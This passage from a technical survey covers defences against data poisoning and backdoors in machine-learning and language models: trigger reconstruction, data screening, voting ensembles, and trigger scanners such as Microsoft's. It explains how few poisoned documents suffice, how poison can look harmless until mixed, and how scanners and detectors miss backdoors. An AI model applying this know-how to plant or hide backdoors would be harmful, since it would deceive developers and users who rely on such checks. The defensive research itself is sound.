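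Kaneko tested the argument on four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The first experiment used sequences of 16 numbers as inputs and two rules, each partly kept secret by the attacker. One rule depended on a single secret position in the sequence. The other combined all 16 positions using secret weights, which makes it very hard to learn through ordinary training. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions of each rule's output on new inputs, after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing would score 50%.

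| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 |

With only ten triggered examples, neither side did much better than chance on the easy rule. With 1,000, the attacker reached 68–83% and the defender 67–79%. On the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82–87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning a rule that worked on new inputs. Ordinary training methods failed here, but sequences of 16 numbers are too short for the rule to be cryptographically secure, so the experiment illustrates the theorem's second case without testing its full strength.

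A second experiment used rules that fired only when a text contained every string in a chosen set of one to ten, and measured how many examples each side needed to reach 95% accuracy. The typical numbers for attacker and defender were the same or one step apart on a scale where each step is roughly a threefold increase. In the third experiment, the attacker's accuracy averaged over the four models was 86% for rules based on sentence structure, 79% for writing style and 90% for word statistics. The defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

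### What the reconstruction result leaves open

Obtaining labelled examples of triggered inputs may be the hardest part for the defender. Kaneko suggests that they could come from red-teaming or from an investigation after an attack. In part of the second experiment, the defender instead searched the backdoored model for likely triggers and labelled inputs by checking whether the backdoor fired. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten strings most runs did not reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. This defender also knew what output the attacker wanted, which a real defender may not know.

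The theorem also requires the attacker's training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is later judged. It does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret, because those inputs can carry information about the rule that the labels do not. Some clean-label attacks optimise their poison this way and are therefore not covered. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy with such inputs, but the theorem does not rule one out.

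The result also does not contradict the theorems about undetectable backdoors. In those theorems, the attacker tampers with random numbers, weights or the finished function instead of labels, and reconstructing a rule is a separate task from detecting a backdoor. The reconstructed rule is a trained model, so it can filter inputs, but a person may not be able to read it. An efficient method can also require a lot of computation, because repeating the attacker's procedure could mean retraining a large language model.

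The result is of little use for triggerless attacks, because a defender with a labelled example of the one affected input would already know the target.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even when detection is infeasible. The defender treats every model as suspect and processes it in a way that would remove any backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

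The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4, the defender picks a random number such as 10 and uses the program to calculate 3 + 10 = 13, then 4 − 10 = 94, and finally 13 + 94 = 7. If each step has a 15% chance of error, all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 3 + 4 wrong.

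The same reasoning can apply to a model. An attacker can corrupt its answers on only a few chosen inputs without lowering clean accuracy. If the defender can work out the answer to one input from the model's answers to random ones, those random inputs will rarely include a corrupted one. The defence covers triggerless attacks as well as backdoors, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the corrupted inputs.

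It requires the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three classes of function, all with uniformly distributed inputs.

The first class is Fourier-heavy functions. Any function of variables that are each +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those variables. It is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has an absolute value of at least some threshold τ. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few variables. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which products matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, clean data. If the model's average squared error is at most (τ/6)², or 0.0025 for τ = 0.3, the attacker cannot hide an important product or add a false one. This method produces an entire clean model, and for some functions in the class it takes far less computation than any known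 way of learning from clean data alone.

The second class is functions that are close to linear. The defender cleans one answer at a time. To do this, they choose two random inputs on a straight line with the original input, extend the line through the model's two answers to estimate the correct answer, and take the median estimate over many repetitions. This needs no clean data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of features, but it magnifies small errors. For a linear function of 100 features, the proof guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the model is within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. A refined version magnifies errors less, but it needs some clean data and assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless.

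The third class is functions close to polynomials, for which a similar method uses more points on each line. The magnification grows very quickly with the polynomial's degree.

A simpler defence is to average the model's answers over small random changes to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues also explain why this is unreliable: an attacker can corrupt all the answers near a chosen input without noticeably affecting overall accuracy. Their own methods query inputs that are each typical of the whole distribution, so the attacker cannot defeat them this way.

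This setting reverses one feature of Christiano and colleagues' game. The attacker may choose which input to corrupt, but nature chooses the distribution and the correct answers. The defender needs only black-box access and obtains an answer that is accurate on average and essentially independent of the attacker's choices, though not every individual answer is guaranteed to be correct.

A defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of clean examples, but usually has to assume that the correct answers belong to a suitable class. Nobody has shown that labels for photographs or text do. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models. They also prove that no method of this kind can beat learning from scratch for every distribution. If the correct answers follow no pattern at all, the defender can learn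 nothing about one input from the model's answers on others, and has no advantage over someone who collects clean data and trains a new model.

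## Searching the training data for poisoned examples

A developer needs clean data to train a clean model, but modern training sets contain far more text or images than people can check, and poisoned examples may be a tiny part of them.

### How few documents are enough

Souly and colleagues provide the best evidence on how little poison an attacker needs. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight and mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

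The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200, while the attack failed with 100. Fine-tuning gave a similar result, in that raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

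Producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison and whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned kept their backdoors through post-training, but were trained on over 200 times as much poison as 250 of these documents. No one has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion weights.

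If 250 poisoned documents are enough to attack both the smallest and the largest model, the larger model's extra training data doesn't protect it. The extra data would help if the attack needed a fixed share of the training text. At 0.1%, a share used in earlier research, the attacker would have to supply about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

The percentage of poisoned documents still affects how hard they are for a defender to find. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 at random has a 2.5% chance of finding at least one. Larger training sets make the search longer without requiring the attacker to add more poisoned documents. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, nevertheless considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first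 and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

### What a good screen would flag

Suppose a developer has an automatic screen that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. On the same 100 million documents, it flags

0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000 clean documents

Only about one in 400 flagged documents is poisoned. Whether this is a problem depends on how the developer plans to use the flagged set.

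Deleting everything the screen flags removes 0.1% of the data and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who cannot adapt to the screen would need about 25,000 poisoned documents to get 250 past it. But the deleted documents may be more valuable than their number suggests. A screen that looks for unusual examples will tend to flag rare but legitimate ones, which Feldman argued a model needs in order to be accurate.

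Finding out whether an attack took place is much harder. At a minute per document, one person would need about 1,670 hours to check everything flagged. Counting the flags would not reveal an attack either. Even if the developer knew the false positive rate exactly and the errors were independent, the number of clean documents flagged would typically vary by about 316 (the square root of 100,000) from one collection to another, so an extra 248 would not stand out.

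The 99% detection rate is also optimistic if the screen looks for harmful content. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes two datasets of false statements, one of which made a language model more misaligned (more inclined to harmful behaviour its developers did not intend) than the other. The datasets did not visibly differ in harmful content, and a detector that used the model's internal response gave them similar scores. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, also found that data that passes safety screening can still misalign a model.

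### Outliers in a network's representations

Other methods look at how a trained network represents each example rather than at the example's visible content. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) starts by training a network on the suspect data. The trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label, so training amplifies it. Poisoned and clean images can therefore become separable in the network's inner layers, even though they may be hard to tell apart by their pixels.

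The method takes one label at a time. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives the score for example j as

s_j = (h_j − h̄) · v

Here h_j is the list of numbers that an inner layer computes for example j, h̄ is the average of these lists over all examples with the same label, and v is the direction in which the lists vary most. If the poisoned examples form a separate group, v should lie along the line between that group and the clean one, so the poisoned examples get extreme scores. The developer removes the examples with extreme scores and trains again.

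This works only if the poison accounts for enough of the variation. If a share p of the examples is poisoned and the centres of the poisoned and clean groups are a distance Δ apart, the gap adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. That line becomes the main direction of variation only if the added variance exceeds roughly σ², the largest variance that clean examples have in any direction. Δ must be more than about 3.3σ with 10% poison and about 10σ with 1%. For 250 poisoned documents in a collection of 100 million, with no labels to divide the collection into smaller groups, Δ would have to be over 600σ. A method that works on a heavily poisoned image class may therefore be useless on a web-scale collection.

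*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) similarly relies on the idea that a network may label two images "speed limit" for different reasons, one because of the sign and the other because of a trigger. The method takes the last hidden layer's output for all examples with a given label, compresses it to fewer dimensions and divides it into two clusters. In a common version, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison. But the algorithm always produces two clusters, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the split alone is not evidence of an attack. If the trigger is very subtle, poisoned and clean examples may also remain mixed together.

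Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found uneven results when they tested defences against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, each attack worked about 90% of the time or more. Activation clustering reduced one attack's success rate to 4% but left the other three at 89–94%. SPECTRE, which rescales the representations so that large natural variation is less likely to hide the poison, left those three at 56–90%.

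For text, *SCOUT* (2025) measures how strongly individual words push a temporary model towards a label. It removes examples containing words with unusually strong and consistent effects, then trains the final model on the rest. This can catch a trigger word that looks natural in its sentence, but it assumes that the trigger acts through individual words.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Influence methods start from a model's behaviour and work back to the data. They estimate how an output would change if one training example were missing. Retraining without each example in turn would answer this directly but take far too long, so *IF-GUIDE* (2025) and similar work use an approximation. In its standard form, removing example i from n training examples changes an output f by about

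(1/n) · ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

where ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on that example, ∇f is the gradient of the output, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. If f is the log-probability of a bad answer, the examples whose removal would lower it most are the suspects. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody can compute it in full. *IF-GUIDE* uses a compressed approximation to find training examples that promote toxic output in models of this size, and then penalises those examples during training.

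Influence methods need a bad answer to trace, and *Knowingly Wrong* notes that a developer screening data before fine-tuning doesn't have one yet. The methods are therefore better suited to investigating an incident, or to checking inputs the defender already suspects, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did.

Poisoned examples are also harder to find when they are redundant. If 250 documents teach the same rule, removing any one may change almost nothing, so each can have a low score even though together they caused the behaviour. Khaddaj and colleagues ran into a similar problem when their models had already learned the trigger from other poisoned images.

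### Cleaning from a few verified examples

After an investigation, the defender may also have a few examples that experts have confirmed as poisoned. Most methods that use verified data need only clean examples, often hundreds or thousands. SAGE uses both clean and poisoned examples and needs far fewer. Its standard set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

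Training a classifier on 22 images would overfit badly, so Han and colleagues first train a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. They then freeze it and compare every suspect image i with each verified image j:

ĝ_i = Σ_j exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · sim(i, j))

The similarity sim(i, j) is at most 1, g_j is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much extra weight the most similar images get. The score is the weighted share of verified images that are poisoned, and SAGE removes the suspect if its score is at least 0.5. For example, if τ is 10 and an image has similarity 0.5 to all 20 clean examples and 0.9 to both poisoned ones, its score is 0.85 and SAGE removes it. With a similarity of 0.7 to the poisoned examples instead, the score would be 0.42 and SAGE would keep the image.

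The researchers tested three triggerless attacks at three strengths, with 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average in every setting. The attacks succeeded in 15–100% of trials without a defence and in 0–5% after cleaning. Each setting had only 20 trials, so 5% means one success. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

SAGE removed 769 to 995 images on average, or 1.5–2.0% of the data. Of the removed images, 35–51% were clean, a false positive rate of roughly 0.6–1.0%. Losing that many clean images is acceptable when 1% of the data is poisoned, but at the same false positive rate, a search for 250 poisoned documents among 100 million would flag at least half a million clean ones.

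Defences that reduce attack success equally can discard very different amounts of data. In one setting, SAGE and an older method, EPIC, both reduced attack success to 5%. SAGE removed about 900 images, while EPIC removed about 20,000, or 40% of the dataset, including only about 60 of the 500 poisoned images.

SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though that was enough to reduce attack success from 30% to 10%. It also did less well against the four CIFAR-10 backdoors, whose success rates were still between 13% and 46% after cleaning. SAGE removed many times more clean images when the researchers picked the verified clean examples at random instead of evenly across classes.

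The hardest step may be confirming the first two poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images of this general type. If inspectors recognise 14% of them and 1% of the data is poisoned, they would have to inspect about 1,400 images to find two. Careful forensic work could catch a larger share, but it takes longer per image. The method also relies on the remaining poison resembling the confirmed examples, so it could miss a second, different attack on the same dataset.

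### Data that is harmless until mixed

A developer might instead test a suspicious batch by training a model on it and checking how the model behaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this test can make dangerous data look safe.

In their main experiment, the researchers designed the poison to make an 8-billion-parameter language model answer in German whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. The 5,000 poisoned examples contained only requests for numbers and lists of numbers, with no German. A model fine-tuned on these alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the name appeared and never when it did not. Training for as many steps on the poison alone did not have this effect.

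With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the model never answered in German if the data were all clean or all poisoned. It did so most often, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the examples were poisoned. In another experiment, adding clean data also raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for the original model. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding clean data raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

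The researchers' explanation is that the trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can attribute the German to either. The task is the more prominent of the two, and training favours it. Ordinary conversations do not involve that task, so nothing happens. Clean examples show the task without the trigger and without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. In a simplified regression model, the fraction of the behaviour that appears in ordinary conversations with the trigger is

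L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for closely matching data. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L ≈ 0.03 on their own and L ≈ 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean ones. These are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence. The formula also fails to explain why a second language model learned the behaviour from poison alone when there was enough of it.

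Developers who combine data from several suppliers should therefore test the mixture as well as each part. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, since these can act as triggers. They have not tested this as a defence, though removing the names from all examples eliminated the effect in each of the nine settings they tried. Their language experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, so it is not known how often the effect occurs by accident or in pretraining.

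### Voting instead of searching

The voting defence that Wang and colleagues analysed gives a guarantee without detecting poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed it for deep networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k slices, one for each model. The rule uses only the example's content, so adding a poisoned example cannot move other examples to different slices. The training procedure, including its random numbers, is also fixed, so a model changes only if its slice does.

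If 150 models vote "plane" and 60 vote "bird", adding 45 poisoned examples can at worst tie the vote at 105 each. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay "plane" with up to 45 added examples if ties go to "plane", or 44 if they go to "bird". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different slice. The guarantee covers only 22 altered examples in either case.

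The calculation does not depend on what the poison looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it applies to backdoors as well as triggerless attacks, provided that the trigger would not fool the models without poisoning. The calculation guarantees that the poison did not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

This method lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi report the following results for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

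| What the attacker can change | Slices | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the data | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Any part of the data | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Any part of the data | 1,000 | 44.52% | None, since accuracy is below 50% |
| Labels only | 50 | 90.89% | 25 |
| Labels only | 250 | 90.33% | 124 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

An ordinary network reaches about 95% accuracy on this dataset. With 50 slices, accuracy is about 25 points lower and the guarantee covers nine changes, while the attacks Han and colleagues tested used 500 poisoned images. Using more slices raises the highest possible guarantee, k/2, but makes the models less accurate, so they agree less often.

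The label-only results are much better because the developer trusts the images. All the models can then share features learned from the whole unlabelled dataset, and each slice only has to supply labels. Clean-label poisoning alters the images, so the developer can no longer trust them.

Later work has reduced these drawbacks somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models, assigned in a fixed pattern. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* calculates how many changed labels it takes to change a model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. On CIFAR-10, ten slices then tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median case than 1,000 slices did under the old calculation. For networks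 that classify linked data, such as papers that cite each other, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to just over 20% with 100 slices and that a different training method generally restored it to 70–80%. Such improvements may have a limit, because if the conjecture of Wang and colleagues is true, voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

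*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models. Its guarantee can cover a particular harmful output instead of every change of wording, which matters because many differently worded answers are equally acceptable. In one experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 slices and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-weight model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 changes to make the system choose a different tool call. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, though running them in parallel would avoid most of the delay.

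Voting can also protect against attacks larger than the guarantee covers. A vote among 20 models can guarantee safety against at most ten changes. Ghitu and Wicker tested an attack that tampered with 10% of the human preference data used to fine-tune a model. It succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against single models, but less than 6% of the time against groups of 20.

All 500 copies in the tool-use experiment started from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining data could affect every vote. To extend the guarantee to pretraining, a developer would have to train each model from scratch on a separate slice of the data. Tolerating 250 added documents would require at least 500 models, even if they all voted the same way. Splitting the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model among 500 models would leave each with 520 million, less than a twentieth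 of what their smallest model normally received.

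## Searching a trained model for a backdoor

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to search for poison or to divide among voting models. They have only the weights and perhaps some clean examples of their own. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed operate at this stage, which is commonly considered the worst case for a defender because the attack has already succeeded. A defender can look for the trigger itself or compare the model with one they trust.

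### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

*Neural Cleanse*, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known early method of trigger inversion. It assumes that a backdoor works as a shortcut to the attacker's label. Making a clean model classify every picture as a ship takes a large change to each picture, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor for "ship". The defender finds the smallest pattern that forces each label, then checks whether one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others.

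To do this, the defender combines a clean image x with a pattern p, using a mask m that has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each label y, the defender searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

(average loss of f(x′) if y were the correct label) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. Here |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which serves as the pattern's size, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. The search needs white-box access because it uses gradients to work out how each pixel should change.

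Suppose the smallest patterns for a ten-class model have sizes 52, 48, 50, 55, 45, 51, 49, 53, 47 and 12. The median is 49.5. The distances from it are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 5.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 37.5, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 2.5. The outlier score is

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when sizes follow a bell curve. The last label scores 37.5 / 3.71 ≈ 10.1, well above the cut-off of 2, and the next highest score is 1.5. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would work less well, because the small pattern would itself increase the standard deviation and lower the label's score to about 2.8.

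A cut-off of 2 can produce many false positives. If a clean model's pattern sizes followed a bell curve, each label would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. About a fifth of clean ten-class models would then have at least one suspicious label, and a clean model with 1,000 classes would have about 23. Real sizes may not follow a bell curve. Natural backdoors, such as the junco patch that Liu and colleagues described, can also give clean models unusually small patterns.

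The method misses backdoors that break its assumptions. A large trigger does not produce the small pattern the method searches for, and the comparison between labels works only if most of them are clean. The method also cannot detect triggerless attacks, which leave no pattern to find.

### Why language models are harder to search

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, but a language model has no short list of labels. Its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, so even one search per token would be slow. A backdoor's output may also be a whole sentence or a program, in which case the possible outputs, like the possible triggers, are too many to list.

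Text also can't be changed gradually. A search program can make a pixel slightly redder and check whether the attacker's label becomes more likely, but it has to replace a word entirely. One method in the TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues searches for a trigger and an output together. Its detection score is the share of ordinary prompts on which adding the candidate trigger produces the candidate output. This avoids a separate search for every output, but it suits only backdoors that always produce the same text. Some backdoors in the tests needed two phrases in different parts of the input, so a search that found only one phrase would not activate them.

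A trigger may also be a situation, such as a particular year, that an attacker or user can express in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal representations. They assumed that the defender already knew the harmful action, which is a considerable advantage. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

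### Using what the model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, avoid searching all possible text by getting the model to reveal candidates. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger, with little prompting. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
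2. Find strings that recur in these outputs and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step is

L = average over prompts of (γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D)

where a low value is suspicious. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, and is low when the model handles the trigger almost separately. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger makes the answer predictable. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. The scanner only has to run the model, so it needs no gradients and no further training.

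The fourth step depends on the backdoor's behaviour. For backdoors that always produce the same text, the scanner runs the model on 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Normally, questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water get different answers. If adding a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it flags the model if adding a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security vulnerabilities.

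The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Base model | Backdoor's behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed text | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed text | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | Fixed text | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed text | 10 of 12 |
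| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | Fixed text | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed text | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-text backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close to the cut-off because a harmless phrase led that model to give very similar answers.

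In two of the five fixed-text cases that the scanner missed, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of the attacker's output above the trigger. Adding those fragments to a prompt had no effect, so the scanner passed the model. A person who read the list might still have become suspicious, because the fragments came from the text that the backdoor produced.

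The scanner does not always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The effect of partial triggers varied between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond to them less often. Such a backdoor would be harder to find with a scanner that relies on partial matches.

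### How far the scanner's results go

The 41 fixed-text models all had the same trigger and output but differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The 88% therefore shows that the scanner can find this backdoor in many models, but it is much weaker evidence about how many different backdoors the scanner would find.

Those models had also been trained on a lot of poisoned data. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples in the dataset for the team's own fixed-text models were poisoned. On average, the trigger appeared in 54–95% of the outputs collected in the first step, depending on the base model. Souly and colleagues used far rarer poison in pretraining, which a model might reproduce much less readily. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker plants the backdoor through fine-tuning.

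Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. If the rate were 21%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13, so the result is compatible with any rate from zero to about a fifth.

The 13 models were also tested only for fixed-text behaviour. This matters because one of the five insecure-code detections relied on a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger. The researchers treat it as an inexact trigger, and it may be one, but some fragments might also lead a clean model to write less secure code. Chance could also produce a detection, since the test used only 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 15% of the time, or on an average of three prompts out of 20. A candidate would need at least seven vulnerable programs to more than double that, which happens by chance about 2% of the time. With ten independent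 candidates, the chance that at least one reaches seven is about 20%.

Whoever runs the scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the exact output, but does have to choose a final test that suits the behaviour. A backdoor that made a model subtly biased, for example, would need a test that neither experiment provides. The researchers also used different weights in the scoring formula for the two behaviours.

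*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the scanner, adds that the tool needs the model's files and therefore cannot examine a model available only through an online service. It works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other types, such as those that developers plant to identify their own models. The team had not tried it on models that handle images or sound as well as text. Microsoft recommends it as one of several layers of defence.

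### Comparing the suspect with another model

Instead of looking for memorised poison, a defender can look for inputs that the suspect model processes in an unusual way. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then gives both models a larger set of prompts and scores each prompt x by how much the two disagree:

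s(x) = Σ_l ‖ r_l(x) − h_l(x) ‖

Here h_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l of the suspect, r_l(x) is the corresponding list in the copy, and the double bars denote the distance between them. A high score suggests that the suspect computes something the copy did not learn from the ordinary prompts. The method can work even if the evaluation set doesn't include the trigger, because prompts related in meaning to the trigger may also score highly.

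To test this, the researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Another language model generated the groups without being told that any backdoor existed, though the researchers specified a few groups related to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups, but a defender who did not know the trigger could not check this.

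The main measure of success is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is 1 when the most relevant groups are at the top of the ranking. Each group contributes its relevance divided by log₂(rank + 1), so it gets full weight at rank 1, half at rank 3 and about 29% at rank 10. The group at the bottom of the list still gets 11%, so a random ranking scores above zero.

For eight backdoored models, nDCG ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, while random rankings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. For the top ten groups alone, nDCG ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for random rankings. A defender who read the groups in ranked order would therefore usually find something relevant much sooner than one who read them at random. The lowest full-ranking score, 0.40, was for a fixed-text backdoor, a type that Microsoft's scanner usually found.

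The two methods also differ in how much they depend on memorisation. When Haselhorst and colleagues let one of their backdoored models generate 512 texts freely, only one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner looks for recurring strings, so a single text would be of little use to it. However, this tested only memorisation, not the complete scanner. About 5% of the examples Haselhorst and colleagues used to plant their backdoors contained the trigger, a tenth of the share for Microsoft's fixed-text models, and their triggers were kinds of request rather than fixed phrases. Either difference could explain why the model generated so little text related to the backdoor.

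Activation matching ranked that one text second of the 512. Together, the two methods could narrow several hundred outputs to a few that a person can read, even when the poison is too rare to show up as a repeated string.

Ranking the prompts does not by itself show that a model has a backdoor, because some prompt will rank first even for a clean model. The defender still needs a cut-off, and clean models to test it on. The method also found behaviour that no attacker had planted, such as avoiding certain political topics, so a high score does not establish that anyone tampered with the model. And if the supposedly clean public model had the same backdoor as the suspect, the two might agree on the inputs that trigger it, and the comparison could miss it.

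### Checking a checkpoint against its original

A defender who has the original version of a model can compare its weights with those of the suspect model. Such checks have become more urgent for coding agents. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both cause an attacker's code to run on the victim's machine.

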